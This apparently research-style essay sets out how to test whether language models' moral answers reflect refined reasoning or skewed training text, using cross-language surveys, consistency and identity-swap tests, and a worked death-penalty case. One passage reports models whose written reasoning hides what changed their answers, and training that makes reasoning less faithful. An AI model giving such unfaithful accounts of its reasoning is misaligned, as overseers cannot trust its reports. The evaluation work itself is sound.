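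On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in all languages stayed near the range of Western publics. Vicario and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how the model differs from publics outside the West. In their results section, they call it more restrictive than those publics. In their discussion, they place its answers in the range of Western publics, which accept these things more than other publics do, and this implies that the model is more permissive. The second account is more plausible, but an evaluator should check the country figures before relying on either.

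Part of the convergence in the study comes from its method. Twelve Latin American countries and territories, from Mexico to Uruguay, used only Spanish questionnaires, so the model's score was the same for each, even though their publics have different views on abortion and divorce. This can't explain the more important finding, that the model's answers in Hindi or Arabic moved closer to its answers in English.

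Asking a model to estimate what people in a country think is different from asking for its own views. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Zewail and colleagues that used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how much Westerners care about moral concerns and underestimated how much other people do, even when the researchers used local languages such as Arabic and Urdu. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that some newer models estimated national views better than older ones, although a tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better than chance.

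A model's estimates of public opinion can help to interpret its own moral view, though they don't reveal it. If a model correctly estimates that most people in Morocco accept smacking, can set out their reasons and still answers that smacking is wrong, a lack of information about local opinion can't explain the divergence. If its estimate is far off, it has probably learned little from Moroccan writers, and its answers in Arabic will be a poor test of whether it copies their views.

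### Why agreement is weak evidence

English dominates the web and developers everywhere want as much text as they can get, so models from different companies probably share much of their training text. Some developers also train new models on the output of older ones, because a small model can learn from a large one with little compute. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes that OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did this with GPT models. The allegation is unproven, but if a new model picks up an older one's values along with its skills, the agreement between them adds no independent evidence.

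Even models trained on separate languages could agree, because the people who write online may be alike everywhere. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be able to read, use the internet or produce text that AI companies can easily collect. Those who do write are therefore likely to be more urban and better educated than their neighbours.

Suppose graduates are 10 per cent of adults in one country and 45 per cent in another. In both, 70 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of other people reject smacking. Then 34 per cent of the first public and 48 per cent of the second reject it, so most people in both countries accept it. If graduates write 80 per cent of the text in each language, 62 per cent of the views in each set of text are against smacking. Two models, each trained on only one of the languages, would then differ from the majority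 view in the same direction, even with no training documents in common.

Graduates don't all think alike. In Wightman and colleagues' European comparison, country mattered as well as social traits. Writers in Warsaw and Stockholm probably resemble each other more than the two publics do, though they still differ.

The World Values Survey could help measure the extent of this. It asks people how often they get information from the internet and records their education and the size of their town. An evaluator could compare daily internet users with people in the same country who never go online, then check whether daily users in different countries agree more closely with one another than non-users do. The correlation of 0.69 between internet use and similarity to GPT can't replace this comparison because it describes countries, not the people in them. Liberal countries could have more internet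 users even if users and non-users within each country held identical views.

If daily users largely agree with one another, the skew explanation also predicts agreement across languages, so finding it would hardly favour refinement. The comparison would still be imperfect, since most people who read online write very little. Evaluators should also avoid using an online sample to represent a whole public. Dolan notes that the main sample in Zewail and colleagues' study came from the internet and may have been unusually educated and well connected. Such a sample would make a model look closer to the public than it is.

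A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of extra witnesses. Suppose there are *n* models whose errors are equally large, and any two of the errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of their answers is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray. If each error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated errors has variance *v* × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, and the average of *m* independent errors has variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

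The Economist gave the survey to 25 models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the models would count as 25 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent models. At a correlation of 0.5 they would count as 1.9, and at 0.2 as 4.3. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand models would count as less than 1.25.

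The same caution applies to successive versions of a single product. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compares five versions of GPT, released between May 2020 and May 2024, with the World Values Survey. The comparison shows how one company's models changed, but the versions' training text overlaps, so their results are far from independent.

The formula uses the correlation between the models' errors, not between their answers, because accurate models would agree even if their errors were unrelated. Nobody can look up the correct answer on smacking children, so an evaluator would have to estimate the correlation from how often models make the same mistake on factual questions, such as what studies of child development have found. Errors about morality may be more or less alike than errors about facts, so the evaluator should try several values for the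 correlation.

Suppose 25 models each give a liberal answer, and each answer has the likelihood ratio of about 1.06 from the earlier example. If the models were independent, an evaluator who began with even odds would put the probability of refinement at 79 per cent. If together they provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, the probability rises to only about 52 per cent. By contrast, a single objection on the invented degree question raised it to 80 per cent.

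### When answers differ between languages

An evaluator who discounts agreement so heavily should be equally careful with disagreement. A model that rejects smacking in Swedish but accepts it in another language may be copying two groups of writers. It may also understand the other language poorly, or the translations may differ, with one using a word for a light slap and the other a word for a beating. Before drawing a conclusion, the evaluator should have native speakers check the translations and should ask the model to explain, in each language, how it interprets the question.

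Answers can also differ between languages for good reasons. Waight and colleagues included a small study of vaccine schedules, which vary by country. A parent who asks in Polish when to vaccinate a baby probably lives in Poland and needs the Polish schedule, so giving the same answer in every language would be a mistake. Similarly, whether adults ought to take in their elderly parents may depend on whether the country has pensions and decent care homes. People who think the same moral principles should apply everywhere can still accept that the facts differ.

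Stating the country in the question separates the effect of circumstances from the effect of language. The evaluator describes a family in Egypt and asks, in English and in Arabic, whether the children should take in their parents, then does the same for a family in Canada. Suppose the model says yes in 70 per cent of its English answers and 72 per cent of its Arabic answers for the Egyptian family, and in 40 and 43 per cent for the Canadian family. Changing the country then shifts the answers by about 30 points, while changing the language shifts them by only 2 or 3, so the model is responding to the families' circumstances or to a stereotype of them. If the figures had been 40 per cent in English and 70 per cent in Arabic for both families, circumstances could not explain the difference between languages.

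Waight and colleagues' design passes this check because both versions of each question were about the same country. Different circumstances therefore can't explain why a model praises a government more in one language than in the other. The result doesn't show which answer is more accurate, since English text may be too hostile to some governments and official news in Turkmen is surely too favorable to Turkmenistan's. The team's training experiment shows that official news can cause this kind of shift, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the sources and not from better judgment in either language.

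A failure is also evidence only about the subject tested. A model that repeats official views of a president in Vietnamese may still give the same well-supported answer about smacking children in every language. Vicario and colleagues' results differ so much between bribery, sexual morality and political violence that an average over all subjects would not accurately describe any of them.

### What a convincing pass would need

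The best evidence would come from models trained independently of one another. Researchers could train one base model only on Arabic text and another only on Hindi text, removing translations and other models' output as far as possible. The small Polish models trained on text from before 1918 show that single-language models are feasible, although they would have to be much larger to reason well about a new moral question. Until such models exist, an evaluator can use the base version of an open multilingual model and focus on languages with plenty of text originally written in them.

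The evaluator would then count the opinions in each language's text, as Ceron and colleagues did for English, and look for questions on which most local writers take a side that an impartial person would probably reject. People from several countries should judge which side that is before they see the model's answers. If the model sided against the writers in each language, and gave the same answer when the evaluator stated the same facts, copying local text would poorly explain its answers.

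Some of the questions should cover issues on which writers in English are in the wrong. For example, rich countries subsidise their farmers, which can push down the prices that farmers in poor countries get. If most writers in English defend these subsidies, a model that only repeated their views would defend them in Hindi too. A model that objected to the subsidies in both languages would be disagreeing with the writers who supply most of its training text, and its view would be hard to call Western. If a model disagrees with Kenyans and Pakistanis but never with Americans, skewed sampling is the more likely explanation.

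The strength of the result would still depend on how independent the models were. Suppose three of them pass the test on a question where a pass is four times as likely under refinement as under skew. If the models are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises the probability of refinement from 50 to 98 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three count as only 1.5 independent models, so the ratio is about 8 and the probability rises to 89 per cent.

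## Looking for positive evidence of refinement in the model's reasons

A model could disagree with its writers in every language without having refined their views, because the disagreement might come from its developer's tuning or from error. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) may contain an example. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than 285 Americans did. That looks like greater impartiality, but the researchers caution that it could be a side effect of tuning models to be helpful and avoid harm (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

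We therefore need separate evidence of refinement, and the obvious place to look is the reasons in a model's answers. Suppose a model's answer is that operating on a dog without pain relief is wrong because suffering counts equally, whoever bears it. An evaluator can check whether the model's other answers follow this principle, and whether the argument withstands scrutiny from people who don't already agree.

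| Test | What the evaluator does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Asks about castrating a puppy and a piglet without pain relief | Similar verdicts, or a difference the model also respects elsewhere | Condemns it for the puppy and excuses it for the piglet |
| Identity swap | Describes a patient left in pain and changes only who the patient is | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes with the patient's sex, nationality or criminal record |
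| Fact change | Adds that the piglet gets painkillers that work, or changes a detail that doesn't matter | Only the painkillers weaken the objection | The painkillers make no difference, or the irrelevant detail does |
| Blind judgment | Asks people who accept the practice to assess the argument without knowing its source | They find the facts right and the reasoning sound, even if they still disagree | Only people who already agreed rate it highly |

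### Applying the principle where writers are inconsistent

Farmers in many countries castrate piglets without pain relief, which few dog owners would accept for a puppy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of a model's writers condemn doing this to a puppy and 40 per cent condemn doing it to a piglet. A model that copies its writers should show a gap of about 55 points, or a wider one if it exaggerates majority views, while a model that applies its principle should show hardly any.

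The evaluator should ask about the two animals in separate conversations, because a model that has just condemned one practice may condemn the other only because of its earlier answer. If the model defends the difference, the evaluator can test its reason by applying it to the other animal. For example, a model that excuses the farmer because pain relief costs money should also excuse a dog breeder with the same costs.

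Passing this test is not yet evidence that the model refined its moral views itself, because it could have copied them from a minority of the writers in its training data. The philosopher Peter Singer argued for giving animals' suffering equal consideration in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and many people have since written in support of his view. Cases that few people have discussed, such as the small fish that salmon farmers put in their pens to eat parasites, are more informative. The developer may also have trained the principle into the model, which the evaluator can check by testing the base version. A model could also be consistent by accepting the operation for puppies, which hardly anyone would consider an improvement.

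Models often fail simpler tests of consistency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Models were asked whether the person should leave the call to help, or whether they should stay on the call rather than help. They tended to answer no to both versions, which is contradictory. Cheung and colleagues found two biases behind such answers, one towards doing nothing (omission bias) and one towards the word "no". People also favoured inaction in the first study's 13 moral dilemmas, but less strongly, and they had no comparable bias towards "no". Both biases reappeared in the models when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second study and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit for a third.

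Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the base version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. At least in this model, ordinary chatbot tuning made moral judgment less consistent, so neither the writers nor better reasoning seems to explain these biases.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Anyone who puts ending the deer's suffering first will answer yes and then no, and anyone who opposes the killing will answer no and then yes. Answering no both times leaves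 the deer in pain in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so no view about the deer can justify both answers.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
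| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Random answers would be consistent half the time, so two of the models did worse than chance and GPT-4o mini did barely better. In each family that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model answered no to both versions less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this least often, but it mostly erred the other way, by favouring intervening in both versions.

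These rates are higher than an ordinary set of dilemmas would produce. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided a panel of simulated philosophers, each following a different ethical theory. The average rate of double noes was about 30 per cent on these dilemmas and 17 per cent on a random sample of the full set. None of the eight models is a leading one today, but the newer models Huang tested also leaned towards particular answers.

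Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the bias. Asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering made its answers more consistent on average, and so did asking it to reason step by step. But both methods also produced more double yeses, so part of the apparent improvement was a shift from one bias to the other. Two other methods produced more double noes: asking the model to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again, and asking it to imagine the reverse situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that already leans towards inaction may use further reasoning to justify inaction. If so, a principle that a model states before its verdict is better evidence than one it gives afterwards.

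If a model has refined its moral views itself, it should also give some reasons that writers seldom give. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that models and Reddit users gave for their verdicts on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of the values in the models' reasons. The users' ten most common values made up only 35.2 per cent of the values in their reasons, and nine values were on both lists. This suggests that the models mostly repeated the most common reasons. However, a model could combine common values in a new way, which a count of values would miss. Many different users will also give more varied reasons than one model answering repeatedly.

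### Swapping who suffers

For the identity swap, the evaluator asks the model how wrong it is for a nurse to make a patient wait two hours for pain relief. The patient varies between versions: a man or a woman, a compatriot or a foreigner, a shoplifter or a priest. Every version states the same level of pain, so the model has no reason to guess that one patient suffers more.

Swapping a compatriot for a foreigner is a fair test here, even though people dispute whether nationality matters morally. If a model's stated principle is that all suffering counts equally, giving a foreigner's pain less weight contradicts that principle.

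Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, ran a large test of this kind, but about fairness instead of suffering. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and changed only the subject, producing 14,850 sentences. Nine models labelled each sentence fair or unfair. Every model called sentences about women fair more often than the same sentences about men, and most favoured non-binary people over both. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between non-binary people and men was about 10 percentage points. Sentences addressed to "you" were called fair less often than those about a third person.

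The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The paper reports the same 29.5-point gap between non-binary people and men for Grok 4 and a small Llama model, and its explanation of its measure's direction contradicts its formula. Some test sentences were awkward, such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise from their company", and the models had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning.

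Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that the models favour non-binary people because text about them often deals with equality and inclusion. If they are right, this is a skew effect, since the models learned to link a group with fairness and then applied that link to a question about pay rises. Because the answers about non-binary people look progressive, an evaluator who saw only those might take them for a sign of moral refinement, but the answers about men show that the models treat identical claims differently.

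In other swaps, the models favored law-abiding characters more than people did, and young characters less. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked models whom a driverless car should spare when it can't save everyone. In most of the GPT-4o family, being law-abiding raised a character's chance of survival by about 80 percentage points, compared with 40 in people's choices. Being young raised it by about 20 points, compared with 50. Neither result directly tests the principle about suffering, since death takes away more than comfort and a pedestrian who crosses on red is partly responsible for the danger. But if a model's stated principle is to weigh everyone equally, the large effect of obeying traffic law needs explaining.

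A model that shares the public's partiality probably learned it from text. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and language models both blame driverless cars more than human drivers. Changing a story's narrative perspective can also change a model's verdict, and it reversed between 21 and 27 per cent of verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). An evaluator should therefore keep the narrator the same when swapping the parties, and use many stories so that the quirks of one don't decide the result.

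### Changing a fact that the reason depends on

A model can give a good reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces readers and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which hidden hints changed models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

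To test faithfulness in the piglet case, the evaluator adds that a vet gives the animal painkillers that work during and after the operation. Suppose the model objected in 90 per cent of its original answers. If it objects in 35 per cent with the painkillers, but in 89 per cent when the evaluator instead just moves the farm to another county, its verdict depends on the pain. If the painkillers reduce the figure only to 86 per cent, most of the objections have another cause. The model may have a second reason, such as a belief that nobody should cut healthy animals, which the evaluator can ask for and test in the same way. But if the model gives a new reason each time the last one fails and never changes its verdict, its reasons probably came after the verdict.

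The test is fair only if the principle requires a different answer when the fact changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) deals with this problem in law. It keeps the facts of a case fixed, tells a model to apply a different legal authority and checks whether the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict often proves nothing, because two authorities can lead to the same outcome, so the study relies most on cases where the correct outcomes differ. In the piglet case, replacing an effective painkiller with one that hardly works would be a poor test, because the animal would suffer either way.

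Models' verdicts respond to relevant facts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), extra details about consequences, emotions or relationships made most models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose an action that broke a moral rule. Consequences had the largest average effect, which is consistent with a principle about suffering. The effect of relationships fits that principle less well, because a model that breaks a promise to spare a friend pain but keeps it when a stranger would suffer the same pain doesn't treat all suffering alike.

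A model that performs better may not give more faithful reasons. *RFEval* (2026) tests models by interfering with their reasoning, using arguments that sound confident but leave one step unproven. According to the review of faithfulness research, *RFEval* found that reinforcement training, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, can make reasoning less faithful without making answers less accurate. A newer model's more polished moral arguments could therefore less accurately reflect why it reached its verdicts.

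Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test the link more directly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) located patterns of activity for moral concepts such as care and loyalty in 14 models. Strengthening or weakening these patterns shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways. The patterns formed during bulk training, and tuning later altered some of them. This is good evidence that the models' moral concepts affect their answers, which counts against the idea that they only imitate moral language. It doesn't establish that the reason a model gives is its real one. To test that, an evaluator could weaken the pattern for care and see whether the model's objection to hurting piglets fades too.

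### Asking opponents to judge the argument blind

The evaluator then shows the argument about piglets to people who accept the practice, along with the best human arguments for and against it. An editor first gives all the texts the same length and style, and nobody learns who wrote which. These judges mark factual errors and steps that don't follow, and record whether each text answers their strongest objection. They don't have to change their minds. A farmer might accept that the argument is valid and its facts are right but still think that animals' pain matters less than people's.

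Graders can judge an argument separately from its conclusion, at least when they have detailed criteria. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. To test the criteria, other experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. A language model scored these arguments against the criteria, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference. However, the specialists were mostly from North America and Britain and may share ideas about what good reasoning includes. The criteria also can't show whether a model's reasoning produced its verdict, or whether the model copied a good argument from someone else.

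The best-known comparison of a model with an ethicist measured how people perceived the advice, which is a different question from whether the model's reasons show refinement. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference on nuance.

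Such ratings are weak evidence of refinement. Developers tune chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, so a tuned model should score well whether its views are refined, skewed or put there by the developer. Raters who share the writers' opinions will also tend to approve of a model that repeats them. And a rater who sees one answer at a time can't spot contradictions between answers. For example, advice to leave the injured deer alone may sound humane, and so may advice to let the friend go ahead. Cheung's co-author Maier told Dolan that asking people how good they find a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

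Style can raise the ratings too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than people's, without knowing the source of either. But undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's style. A pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

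People are less likely to prefer a model's advice when they know it came from a model. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 72 per cent of one group in the study said they would not prefer an AI's response. The figure was 53 per cent among people who saw the advice and knew its source, and 46 per cent among those who saw it without knowing. Hiding the source therefore removes a prejudice, but the responses still show only which advice people prefer, and that advice may be bad.

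Persuasiveness is no better as evidence of refinement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterargument. The study did not test human counterarguments, which might have been as persuasive. More importantly, a counterargument opposes whatever the reader thinks. If a model can talk one person out of condemning an act and another into condemning it, at least one of them has not moved towards a better view.

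### Allowing for human inconsistency and uneven models

Few people would pass all four tests. Most people who say they oppose cruelty to animals eat meat without asking how the animal lived. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people who condemn a harmless but disgusting act often still condemn it after giving up every reason for doing so. So a model that fails may still reason better than the people it differs from.

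It is fairer to compare the model with the writers and the public on the same question. If the writers' verdicts on the puppy and the piglet differ by 55 points and the model's by 15, the model fails a strict test but applies the principle more evenly than the writers do. The evaluator should first correct for simple response biases, as Huang did, because a model that tends to answer "no" may have a consistent view of piglets. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found still counts against the models in this comparison, because the people in the study showed less of it.

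Failure on one issue also doesn't invalidate success on another. For example, an evaluator could accept that most of the GPT-4o models were more impartial than people about age but reject the same claim about lawbreakers.

But the tests a model fails can help explain why it passes others. If it is lenient towards grothat progressive writers often defend, its concern for piglets could come from the same tendency, since those writers often defend farm animals too. The evaluator should therefore repeat the tests with people and animals that few writers defend, such as a landlord convicted of fraud or rats in a grain store. A model that objects just as firmly to causing them needless pain is more likely to be applying the principle it states.

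## A full worked case: models and the death penalty

The death penalty is a good case for trying the whole procedure because Gallup has polled Americans about it since 1936 and the positions of two well-known models are on record. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both gave answers that argued against it in the Washington Post's test of political questions. Data is missing for several steps, and the result depends heavily on which opinion poll the evaluator trusts.

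### Whether the models disagree with the public

Gallup's latest figures are 49 per cent in favour of the death penalty for convicted murderers and 45 per cent against. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that support is below half for the first time since 1971. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in the aftermath of Tennessee's failed execution of Christa Pike (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*), so the figure may be temporarily low. But support was only 52 per cent a year earlier and has been falling since its peak of 80 per cent in 1994.

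Pew found much higher support than Gallup. In July 2026, 66 per cent of 3,554 adults, most of whom answered online, were in favour and 32 per cent against, as Oliphant and Cerda (2026) report in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, perhaps because some people don't like to tell an interviewer that they favour executions. Oliphant and Cerda warn against comparing Pew's online results with other organisations' telephone polls. The difference in method probably explains most of the 17-point gap between Pew and Gallup, but nobody knows which figure is closer to what people think.

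A model whose answers favor abolition disagrees with two thirds of the public, according to Pew's figures. Gallup's figures show almost as much support for abolition as opposition, so the model differs from the public mainly in always giving the same answer.

The wording of the question matters too. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the Post took its questions from an earlier study, which asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. This is a question about policy, and someone who thinks murderers deserve to die can still favour abolition because they don't trust the courts to identify murderers correctly. In Pew's survey, 26 per cent of the death penalty's opponents said it was morally justified for a crime like murder. An evaluator should therefore ask the models separately whether executing a murderer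 is wrong.

The Post's instructions may also have made the models more one-sided than usual. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80 to 62 per cent without the 30-word limit, and to 34 per cent without any of the instructions. It also suggests that an instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have prompted the model to argue for one side, because of the word "essay". Those shares cover all the questions, and a figure is missing for how often either model argues for abolition when someone asks in an ordinary way. The calculations below assume that both always do, which probably exaggerates the divergence.

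### Forecasting the writers' view

The table shows the percentage of each American group that favours the death penalty. Pew's 2026 report has no breakdown by religion or sex, so those figures come from older polls and are not comparable with the rest.

| Trait | Percentage in favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Postgraduate degree 52, bachelor's degree 62, some college 69, high school or less 71 | Pew, 2026 |
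| Race | White 70, Asian 65, Hispanic 62, Black 49 | Pew, 2026 |
| Age | 18–29: 59, 30–49: 66, 50–64: 70, 65 and over: 67 | Pew, 2026 |
| Religion | White evangelicals 75, other White Protestants 73, Hispanic Catholics 61, religiously unaffiliated 55, Black Protestants 50 | Pew, 2021 |
| Sex | Men 59, women 52 | An earlier Gallup poll |

The figures by religion are from Pew Research Center's *Most atheists and agnostics oppose the death penalty*, except the figure for the religiously unaffiliated, which is from Deseret News. The figures for men and women are from Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Support for the Death Penalty Lowest in a Half Century*.

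Education alone could not turn the writers against the death penalty on Pew's figures. Even if people with postgraduate degrees had written every word of the training text, 52 per cent of the writers would be in favour. Politics has a larger effect, and Pew's report helpfully breaks down each party's supporters by education:

| | Postgraduate | Bachelor's | Some college | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
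| Democrats and leaners | 36% | 44% | 56% | 60% |
| Republicans and leaners | 81% | 84% | 84% | 87% |

The writer profile needs two assumptions. One is that 64 per cent of the writers are Democrats and the rest Republicans, to match the left-leaning share of political documents that Ceron and colleagues found in Dolma 3. The other is a guess: in both parties, 35 per cent of the writers have a postgraduate degree, 35 per cent a bachelor's degree, 20 per cent some college education and 10 per cent less. Reweighting the survey to this profile gives:

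- Democratic writers: 0.35 × 36 + 0.35 × 44 + 0.20 × 56 + 0.10 × 60 = 45.2 per cent in favour
- Republican writers: 0.35 × 81 + 0.35 × 84 + 0.20 × 84 + 0.10 × 87 = 83.3 per cent in favour
- All writers: 0.64 × 45.2 + 0.36 × 83.3 = 58.9 per cent in favour

The predicted divergence is 58.9 − 66, or about −7 points. If the models never favour the death penalty, the observed divergence is −66 points and the residual is about −59. Exaggeration doesn't explain this residual, because a model that exaggerated its writers' majority view would defend the death penalty.

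Gallup's figures lead to the opposite conclusion. In its 2026 poll, 28 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans supported the death penalty, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au răzgândit după jumătate de secol*, a Romanian news report. Weighting these results by the same party shares gives 0.64 × 28 + 0.36 × 73, or 44 per cent. Education lowered the Pew forecast by another 4 points, and if it had the same effect here, about 40 per cent of the writers would be in favour. A model that exaggerated their majority view would then argue for abolition every time.

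Even on Pew's figures, religious differences might be enough to produce a majority against the death penalty among the writers. In 2021, 65 per cent of atheists and 57 per cent of agnostics were opposed, compared with 39 per cent of all adults. Suppose these two groups make up 9 per cent of adults and average 61 per cent opposed. About 37 per cent of everyone else would then be opposed. If atheists and agnostics wrote 40 per cent of the text, 47 per cent of the writers would be opposed (0.40 × 61 + 0.60 × 37). An evaluator can't simply add those 8 points to the forecast based on party and education, because atheists are more liberal than average. But Pew Research Center found that religious differences remained after accounting for politics, race and age, so some of the 8 points would count. Raising men's share of the text from 49 to 80 per cent would have the opposite effect, adding about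 2 points to support.

Much of the text is also older than these polls. By Gallup's figures, support among Democrats has fallen by 47 points in three decades, which puts it at about 75 per cent in the mid-1990s. A forecast based on opinion in 2026 therefore probably overstates how opposed the writers of older web pages were. But campaigners against executions write a great deal about them, and English text includes writing by Britons and Canadians, whose countries abolished the death penalty decades ago.

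This case lacks a count of the opinions on capital punishment in a model's training text, which would make most of this guesswork unnecessary. The nearest evidence is Ceron and colleagues' count for law and order in general, which found that only a small majority of the documents with a stance opposed tougher policies. Talkie's defence of the death penalty at least suggests that a model's view on this subject follows its training text.

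### Whether information turns people against the death penalty

If the writers are more opposed than the public, the next step is to test whether knowledge explains the difference. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made the best-known claim of this kind in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. He argued that what people tell pollsters matters less than what they would think if they knew the available facts about how the penalty works. He thought most Americans knew little about it and would reject it if they knew more, though a desire for retribution might keep some in favour even then.

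Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested the claim in 1976 with about 180 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Participants gave their opinion of the death penalty before and after reading an essay. Depending on the group, the essay covered whether the penalty deters crime, how courts and prisons carry it out, both, or an unrelated subject. Support fell among those who read about deterrence, but people who strongly wanted retribution were harder to persuade. Amherst is a liberal college town, and participants gave their second opinion right after reading.

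Robert Bohm and colleagues tested the effect of much more information by comparing students in a college course on the death penalty with students in other courses. Support for the death penalty fell during the course, but when the researchers surveyed the students again two to three years later, their opinions had largely returned to where they started. The students may have forgotten what they learned, or the course may have changed what they were willing to tell a teacher more than what they believed.

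Which facts people learn seems to affect their support for the death penalty. Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke (2001) had college students read a short essay, and an essay about innocent people sentenced to death lowered support more than one about deterrence. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, two invented studies of deterrence with opposite results. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and then reported a more extreme opinion. If writers read evidence this way, those who know most about the subject may simply have had the most chances to confirm what they already thought.

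In 2025, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich told 440 Missouri voters the facts of the prisoner Lance Shockley's case, and 65 per cent then supported clemency, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025). Among strong supporters of the death penalty, 23 per cent supported clemency. But people can doubt one conviction and still favour the death penalty, and the effect of the information is unclear without a figure for voters who knew nothing about the case.

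Pew's survey allows a rough check using a national sample. Half of the death penalty's supporters said it deters serious crime, and 90 per cent said it was morally justified. One can use such figures to estimate support among people who hold each of three beliefs that opponents often appeal to. Oliphant and Cerda give the other columns.

| Belief | All adults | Postgraduate | High school or less | Estimated support among those who believe it |
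|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not deter serious crime | 59% | 65% | 54% | 55% |
| There is some risk of executing an innocent person | 73% | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| Black people are more likely than White people to receive it for similar crimes | 49% | 61% | 43% | 52% |

If everyone adopted any one of these beliefs, and then supported the death penalty as often as people who already hold it, a majority would still be in favour. Someone who held all three might well be opposed, but the published figures don't show how many people hold all three. The estimates also assume that the belief shapes the opinion, but people who oppose executions may be more willing to believe that executions are useless. An informed person would not necessarily hold the first belief. In 2012, the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies couldn't show whether the death penalty raises murder rates,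 lowers them or has no effect.

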